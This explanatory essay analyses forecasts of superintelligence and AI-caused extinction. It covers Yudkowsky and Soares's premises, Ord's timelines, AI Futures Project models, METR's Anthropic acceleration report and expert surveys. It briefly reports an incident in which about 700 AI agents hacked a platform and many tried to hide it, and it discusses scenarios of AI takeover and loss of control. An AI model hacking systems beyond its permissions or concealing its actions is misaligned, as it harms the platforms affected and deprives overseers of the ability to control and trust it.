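The argument is incomplete without the premise that superintelligence is likely enough to come early that halting now is worth the lost benefits. In 1950, a similar argument could have supported a worldwide ban on computers, which would have deprived people of more than seventy years of benefits without preventing any deaths from superintelligence.

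How likely early superintelligence must be to justify seeking a halt now depends partly on how long a halt takes to arrange. Suppose countries need three years to negotiate a treaty and put it into force. A treaty started in 2027 would take effect in 2030, and one started in 2030 would take effect in 2033. Starting earlier makes a difference only if someone would otherwise build superintelligence between 2030 and 2033. Both treaties would be too late if it arrived in 2029 and in time if it arrived in 2040.

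For someone who accepts the first premise, a 5% chance of arrival in those three years means the earlier treaty has nearly a 5% chance of preventing human extinction, which would justify very large sacrifices. Someone who puts the chance of arrival at one in ten million could accept all four premises and still reasonably prefer to wait.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some support for the missing premise. According to the companion site, AI at the level of ChatGPT seemed decades away in 2021, then suddenly arrived, and not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it's a long way off. Yudkowsky's 2021 essay develops the second point. One of its characters, Humbali, thinks anyone unsure about AGI should move their median estimate of its arrival later. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine a median 50,000 years from now. That implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand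 years, which is an extremely confident claim, even though such a late median sounds very humble.

This answers people who treat uncertainty as a reason to relax. But uncertainty doesn't show that superintelligence is near, so the premise needs evidence about AI systems and how fast they are improving. By late 2026 it did not need much, since even forecasters who thought the most dangerous systems were probably more than a decade away gave them a substantial chance of arriving within five years.

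The argument depends heavily on the claim about warning, which is more open to dispute. The need for decades of preparation is a reason to start safety research early, but it doesn't by itself require companies to stop. Governments could pay for the research, let development continue, and halt it when danger was close. That plan fails if they can't tell when danger is close or find out too late. In 2021, Yudkowsky advised having a policy that works with no more than two years of warning. If a treaty takes three years, it has to be under way before the warning comes.

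One warning came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and many of them tried to hide it. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that this gave Soares some hope, because it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without any known lasting harm. But an incident like this shows only that AI systems can behave dangerously, and governments would still have to guess how much time they had left.

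### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, agrees that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, but he bases a different plan on that uncertainty. He forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that it is between three and a hundred years away.

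Ord argues that most people should have a similarly wide distribution. Well-informed forecasters disagree so much that choosing a narrow range means assuming most of them are wrong. Many of the forecasters also have wide distributions, which readers forget when they remember only the median.

He warns that officials might misuse this uncertainty in two ways. They might pick whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also think it plausible that it won't. They might also wait for the uncertainty to go away, which will probably happen only when it is too late to do much. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with both warnings.

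Ord differs in what he wants people to do about the later dates. He thinks governments should prepare much more for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five or ten years, such as starting a research field or rising to a senior job in government. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. He also thinks plans should not depend too much on today's politics and companies, since both may be very different by 2035.

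Some people who agree with Ord that the timing is uncertain still want most of the effort to go into preparing for early arrival. They argue that early arrival is more dangerous because the world is less prepared, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. Ord accepts that such work has special advantages, but he proposes dividing the labor so that somebody works on each plausible period.

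In a July 2026 interview, Ord supported a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides to lift it. He calculates that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether there will be a warning. If progress is gradual, he expects increasingly capable systems to make the danger obvious to political leaders, who would then want an agreement to protect their own families and countries. On that view, an institution that takes ten years to build may be ready when leaders want it, but it may be ready too late if the warning never comes.

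The conditional claim would also change which slow projects are worth doing. If building superintelligence with current methods is almost certainly fatal, a new research field that leads to a real understanding of AI or helps bring about a halt is valuable in the later scenarios. A project that only helps society adjust to superintelligence would lose nearly all its value, whatever the date.

### Dates the authors have given

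Soares gave his estimate on a podcast in October 2026. The host, Nicholas Thompson, supplied both the probability and the period by asking whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares agreed and said that this was how it looked to him "at this point". According to Gioino, Soares still has a retirement account from his time at Google but has not paid into it for about ten years. This is weaker evidence of the date he expects than his answer to Thompson, because not saving makes sense for anyone who expects to die before retirement, whether in 2030 or 2045.

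Since Soares doesn't consider extinction inevitable, his estimate includes some chance that people act in time. It also implies a more than 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence within the decade, unless he expects something else to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky has been making dated predictions since he was a teenager. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* and Garfinkel's (2022) critical review of his forecasts, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, describe the early ones.

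| Year | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A self-improving AI surpasses humans in 2020, his "most realistic estimate". | Wrong |
| 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of atoms, arrives no later than 2010. | Wrong |
| 2001 | His own team's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. | Wrong |
| 2021 | His behavior suggests a median for AGI "well before 2050". | Open |

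He once had a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005", although he describes that year as a target more than a forecast. He was about twenty when he made the 1999 predictions, and on his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He called the 2001 estimate "only a guess" when he made it.

Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky's record is mixed at best and that he tends to be too confident about dramatic outcomes. Garfinkel admits that he chose bad predictions and that a full review would look better. He writes that, as far as he knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account. That is partly unfair, since the 2021 essay discusses both the 1999 estimate for AI and the T-shirt. But Yudkowsky refuses to treat his own failures as evidence that nobody else can do better.

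The nanotechnology prediction is the most relevant to the book because it also combined a date with a conditional claim. Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010 and thought that someone would then almost certainly misuse it, with extinction as the likely result. Nobody has built the technology, so the date was wrong and the conditional claim remains untested. The failed prediction is direct evidence only about Yudkowsky's ability to predict dates, though critics can fairly take it as a reason to distrust his confidence in general.

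By 2021 Yudkowsky had become reluctant to give any dates. He wrote that he thought naming years harmed clear thinking, and that he had never tried to work out a median. He attacked Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Yudkowsky thought the method was almost useless for predicting the date and, separately, that the report's dates were too late. The same post says he offers few numbers of his own, apart from a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

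He was probably right about the dates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later post on the same blog, says a forecast centered on the 2050s no longer seems plausible and most estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But it also says Cotra was right that more computing power would keep producing better AI, and that most people who challenged the report's assumptions were wrong. Yudkowsky had suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping much at about GPT-4's level. Models have since gone far beyond that, partly because companies added new kinds of training.

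### Whether the dates contradict the refusal to give one

The companion site says that its authors can't predict "exactly when" dangerous AI will arrive, and Soares's estimate of more than 50% within ten years doesn't specify a year. For example, someone could give each year from 2027 to 2036 a 5.5% chance of being the year of extinction, and leave the other 45% for later years or for survival. This person would agree with Soares about the decade but think extinction unlikely in any particular year. Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" is even less specific.

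But Soares's estimate is in some tension with the rest of the page. *If Anyone Builds It* says that nobody knows whether smarter-than-human AI is imminent or very far off, and it claims no special knowledge about this. Soares's estimate implies some knowledge. Anyone who shares Ord's median of 2038 has to think that Soares probably expects superintelligence too soon. The estimate could still be reasonable. Similarly, a doctor can say that a patient will probably die within ten years without knowing the day, but the doctor needs evidence about that patient. The arguments about alien goals and a first try that has to succeed would be equally strong if superintelligence were fifty years away, so they can't be the evidence for a timeline of a decade.

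In a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky suggested a test for whether someone has such evidence: a model good enough to give a median year should also make bold predictions about the nearer future. The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replied that a wide range of dates is a modest claim and shouldn't require this. Soares could give the same reply, but Yudkowsky did not accept it from Open Philanthropy.

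## How dated forecasts arrive at a year

Anyone who forecasts human extinction by a certain year has to estimate four things: when AI reaches some earlier capability, how long it then takes to reach superintelligence, how long after that the last human dies, and whether anyone halts development along the way. A forecaster who expects AI to take over all programming in 2029, superintelligence a year later, extinction three years after that and no halt will forecast extinction in 2033. If AI doesn't take over programming until 2035, the forecast moves to 2039, even though the forecaster thinks superintelligence is just as dangerous as before.

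*AI 2027* gives dates for the first three parts. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. People survive in one of the scenario's two endings, but in the other a misaligned AI kills everyone in mid-2030, so the lag is a little over two years.

The AI Futures Project has put most of its modeling work into the first two parts. Its quantitative models end at superintelligence, and it assumes there won't be a halt. The 2030 date for the deaths comes from the story. Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that the team wanted to fill this gap. That is a good reason to write a scenario, but the lag between superintelligence and the deaths has much weaker support than the earlier dates.

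### The milestones

The Project forecasts a series of milestones and defines the early ones by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at research as a whole that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

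Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the Project means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence.

The order matters because the early milestones speed up the later ones. Once AI does most AI research, each generation of systems helps build the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. The definitions avoid an argument about which tasks count as programming or research. But companies can keep both their employees and their AI systems, so none will actually have to choose between them, and people could disagree for some time about whether AI has reached a milestone.

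### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The Project uses three measures, each of a quantity that has been growing, to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. For each one, the forecasters guess how high the quantity will be when the Automated Coder exists, then calculate when the trend will reach that level.

The original version used task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long its test tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate, such as 80%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that this length was doubling every four months. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, impressed him enough that he lowered the length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. With a constant doubling time, that change removes about 1.6 doublings and brings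 the forecast forward by about six months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows which task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up as AI improves, and the speed-up they assume can change the forecast year enormously.

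A second method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

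The authors prefer the third method, which uses the speedup that AI gives to programmers. A speedup of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so they track the speedup minus one, which is the part that AI adds. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers were working twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20x, and that the added part was doubling every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

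log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028.

All three inputs are uncertain. For the present speedup, Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks those figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. They also cite an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x. If the true figure was 1.2x, the added part has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the Automated Coder does not arrive until about May 2029.

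The doubling time matters at least as much. The multiplier reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. This estimate was corrected to about three and a half months because the newest model was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who expected slower growth. A doubling time of three and a half months would bring the Automated Coder forward to November 2027, and one of ten months would delay it until early 2030.

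The surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey showed little about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were poorly worded, and METR's previous research had found that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. The growth rate could still be roughly right if employees always exaggerate to the same extent, but not if they became more enthusiastic over those seven months.

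Each author weights the three methods, and the model combines them. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave him about the same date, but he chose the inputs for all of them. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland did see the results of the simple speedup model before setting his own inputs for it. The agreement is therefore less reassuring than agreement between three separate measurements would be.

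### From programming to superintelligence

In the model, once AI has taken over programming, the main remaining limit on research is "research taste", the ability to pick good ideas and experiments. Better taste gets more progress out of the same computing power, and that progress produces AI with better taste. The speed of this loop determines the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI and superintelligence. An August revision made very fast versions of the loop less likely by accounting for the fact that a company must train a new AI model before it benefits from better software.

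The forecasters then adjust the results by judgment. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, noted that the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips. He therefore capped the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in each simulation, choosing at random among two years, five years, ten years and no cap. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case some steps can't happen at the same time. Halstead also thought the model's forecast was overconfident, and cut the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

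Such adjustments can be large. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's date, and TED-AI a year and a half earlier, to account for what he thought the model had missed.

### The revisions up to August 2026

The table gives the median dates from the two forecasters with the longest records. The milestone changes from row to row because the Project has emphasized different milestones at different times.

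| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI (TED-AI) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

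Kokotajlo and Lifland had already made much larger changes to their forecasts. The AI Futures Project reconstructs Kokotajlo's median year for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

During 2025 they moved their dates later. Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario, and Lifland changed his estimate after the team corrected its model. In the spring of 2026 they moved the dates earlier again, because new models had continued the fast growth in task length and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. In its August update, the Project barely changed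 the dates but was somewhat more confident because it had better methods.

### METR's report on Anthropic

That confidence lasted less than three months, until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

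METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x).

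METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration. METR gave little weight to informal staff polls in which some employees claimed to work up to 12 times as fast, because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much. It also warned that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years.

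Other ways of analyzing the scores give an acceleration of 1.1x to 2.9x, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gives 1.4x. The lower figures suggest the acceleration is probably real but could be much smaller than 2x.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains the removal by saying that publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were unsure how to combine it.

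### The November update

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. METR's report was their most important evidence.

They calculated that the report implied that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate gives roughly the same figure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The calculated speedup put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, after more than a year in which the authors thought it was running behind the scenario.

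Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster employees still have to wait for the results.

Lifland and colleagues then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
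| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

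The last method runs the AI Futures Model many times with different inputs and discards every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. This is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is basically right and only its inputs were wrong. But a model that assigned so little probability to METR's finding may also have left out something important, and discarding runs can't fix that. The forecasters looked for explanations of both kinds and reached no firm conclusion.

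Most of the methods also depend on data from Anthropic, so an error there would move several dates at once. If the total acceleration was only 1.3x and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.24x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi, and it would give much less reason to revise the August forecasts.

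Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra, whose 2020 report Yudkowsky attacked, now works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study. Mowshowitz was more cautious, and on thezvi he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility. He pointed out that when growth feeds on itself, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

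### Naam's objection

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts like these exaggerate what AI can do because the benchmarks contain tidy tasks with answers a computer can check. For comparison, Naam cites figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. On real research work, the models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward correction for unclear or impossible requests.

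Benchmark scores would predict task lengths 33 times as long at OpenAI, or about nine hours, and 41 times as long at Google. Some of this gap is expected, because METR's lengths are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* expected such a gap, but calculates that its scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

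A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months, since 33 is about five doublings and Kokotajlo used a four-month doubling time in April. Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a bigger problem for the forecasts, because if the true doubling time is twice as long, all the remaining progress takes twice as long too.

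The Project had partly answered this in August, when it made the speedup of programmers its preferred measure and gave task length less weight. Its November forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate of overall progress, and that estimate could be right even if AI often fails at half-hour tasks. A researcher can give AI many short tasks, check the results and do the remaining work themselves. Anthropic's employees told METR something similar, that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

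Naam and the Project could therefore both be right about 2026. They disagree more about 2027, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do all the work itself, including the long, messy parts that people now do. Naam's figures are evidence that those parts are harder to automate than the benchmarks suggest. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, but Anthropic's redactions make those signs hard for others to assess.

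Naam also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. Some of it came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their finding is compatible with METR's, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, because spending can also pay for more experiments, data or staff.

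### The assumption that nobody slows down

Before August 2026, the Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its documentation implied that they did, but Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not thought much about it and that some of them had assumed the opposite. They then decided that all their forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", because they thought this was more informative than guessing how governments would act.

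The Project's dates are therefore conditional too, but they depend on how fast people build superintelligence. The condition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about the methods people use to build it and how well they understand those methods.

For example, suppose a forecaster thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent it. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 45% (75% of 60%). A newspaper that printed the 60% without the condition would overstate the forecast.

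A slowdown is a real possibility, and the AI Futures Project is trying to bring one about. According to its list of posts, it released a plan called "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026 and proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry that autumn to improve its models more slowly, KSL reports.

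### How newspapers turned an arrival date into a date for extinction

On 31 December 2025, the Project published a new model with later dates for automated programming and superintelligence. Several newspapers and magazines reported this as a delay to the end of the world. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027.

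Kokotajlo had not predicted a date for extinction. Even in the fatal ending of *AI 2027*, people survive until 2030, and *AI 2027* did not claim that this ending was likely to happen on schedule. The new model does not include a date for extinction, so it could not have postponed one.

The story changed further as other outlets repeated it. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will not destroy the world soon"), a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, places the deaths by the middle of the 2030s, while the scenario has them in the middle of 2030. Its headline omits that 2027 was only the team's most likely date for fully autonomous programming, which the article explains further down. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian report based on the Independent's,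 remarks that the apocalypse may be postponed but is not canceled, and has AI clearing people away in the early 2030s.

In its January correction, the AI Futures Project names the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror and describes three kinds of error. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the model's website, which came from Lifland's inputs. Others compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median.

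The year calculated by setting every input to its median can differ from the median of the forecast, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a milestone requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Setting both inputs to their medians puts the milestone in 2030. But the chance that both have happened by then is only 25%, so the median for the milestone is later.

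Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change for Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 reported a delay of about four years, with automated programming in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029. 一色 did warn readers that these dates were representative values from a probability model and that the events didn't have to happen in those months.

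The authors bear some of the blame for the confusion. They named the scenario after a single year, and they conceded in the correction that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024, but not by the time they published. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from April 2025, MIRI predicted a backlash from people who misread the forecast. MIRI regretted that the scenario's authors had made the same prediction only in inconspicuous places such as a footnote, and added that nobody involved was more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years.

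Readers could easily misread the November forecast in the same way. Even a perfect forecaster's median is a poor deadline because, as Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* on thezvi, events should come later than the median half the time.

### What a date can refer to

People who talk about AI "timelines" may mean very different events. Mowshowitz lists six on thezvi, and most of them have appeared in recent forecasts or in *AI 2027*.

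| Event | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone develops an AI with certain capabilities | The Project gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. |
| AI takes over AI research and people no longer play a real part in it | The Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. |
| AI has some particular effect on the physical world | In *AI 2027*, AI automates enough of the economy to survive without people. |
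| Human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the "point of no return") | Mowshowitz thinks this could realistically happen in 2027 but probably won't. |
| AI is visibly in charge | Paul Christiano sees a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to twelve months of November 2026. |
| Every human is dead | This happens in mid-2030 in one ending of *AI 2027*. |

These events need not happen in this order, and the later ones need not happen at all. An AI company could automate its research in 2027 and keep control of the result. An AI could also take over and leave people alive.

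Even careful forecasters sometimes substitute one event for another. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030, and the AI Futures Project, in its history of his views, treats this as a median of 2030 for AGI. He may have expected the two events close together, but someone who expected people to keep control of AGI for several years would give them different dates.

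Lifland's reaction to METR's report could also be misread. He wrote that he feared people could lose control of their future in as little as three months to a year. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said that some people use such language as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, such as a gradual loss of influence. Taken literally, Lifland's sentence is about losing control, which could happen years before people died.

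## Estimates of the chance of extinction by a given year

The AI Futures Project's models end at superintelligence, so they give no probability that everyone will be dead by 2030 or 2036. The only way to get such a number is to ask people. Researchers have asked large groups of AI experts and forecasters, and several prominent people in AI volunteered their own figures in the autumn of 2026. The estimates range from 0% by 2030 to more than 50% within ten years, the latter from Soares.

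### The AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey run in the autumn of 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. Many respondents received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and nobody received more than one.

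| What the question asked | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause this? (no deadline) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control future advanced AI cause this? (no deadline) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

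The 100-year deadline left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by only 1.8 points. Even that could be chance. Different people answered the two questions, and their answers varied so widely that the difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points:

√(23.0² ÷ 1,321 + 22.2² ÷ 655) ≈ 1.07

The true effect of the deadline could therefore be anything from zero to about four points.

A small effect makes sense if respondents thought the danger would come within the century or not at all. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a discussion of the results on the LessWrong forum, thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a hundred years away.

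But when the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. The 100-year window ended in 2123, so that forecast puts nearly half of the probability after the window, and the deadline should have affected the answers more. Another possible explanation is that many people chose a number that felt suitably worried and paid little attention to the deadline.

Answers to the question about losing control support this explanation. Loss of control is one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet respondents' median and mean estimates were higher for loss of control, and the 3.2-point gap between the means is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Mentioning a cause seems to have raised the estimates more than the deadline lowered them.

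The survey also had a conditional question, in which respondents assumed that machines able to do every task will exist at some point and divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean 9%. The assumption removes the chance that such machines never arrive, so this probability should normally be at least as high as the undated one, but the mean was much lower. Respondents may have given less to extinction because the same 100% also had to cover the good outcomes.

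AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says that 10% of the people invited replied and that the analysis covers 1,580 of those who replied. On the question without a deadline, the median answer had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, which suggests a smaller rise in concern. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents giving at least 10% passes one half, even if few people have changed their minds. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 across the three wordings together.

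### The Persuasion Tournament and its successor

Most AI researchers are not practiced forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine their knowledge with the skill of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts individually, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

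Participants in the tournament estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Both groups' medians for 2030 were well under 0.1%. The AI experts' median rose to about 1% for 2050 and 3% for 2100. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' figure, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters also badly underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which is the experts' figure.

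The date affected estimates far more here than in the AI Impacts survey. The experts thought extinction by 2100 was at least thirty times as likely as extinction by 2030. One reason is that the tournament's dates were further apart in relative terms, since 2030 was only eight years away. Another is that each participant gave estimates for all three dates and could check that they were consistent, while each AI Impacts respondent saw only one question.

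The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June 2026 round, which asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

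| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute says rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. This holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The increase is largest for 2030 because, if progress is slow, hardly any AI capable of causing such a disaster would exist by then.

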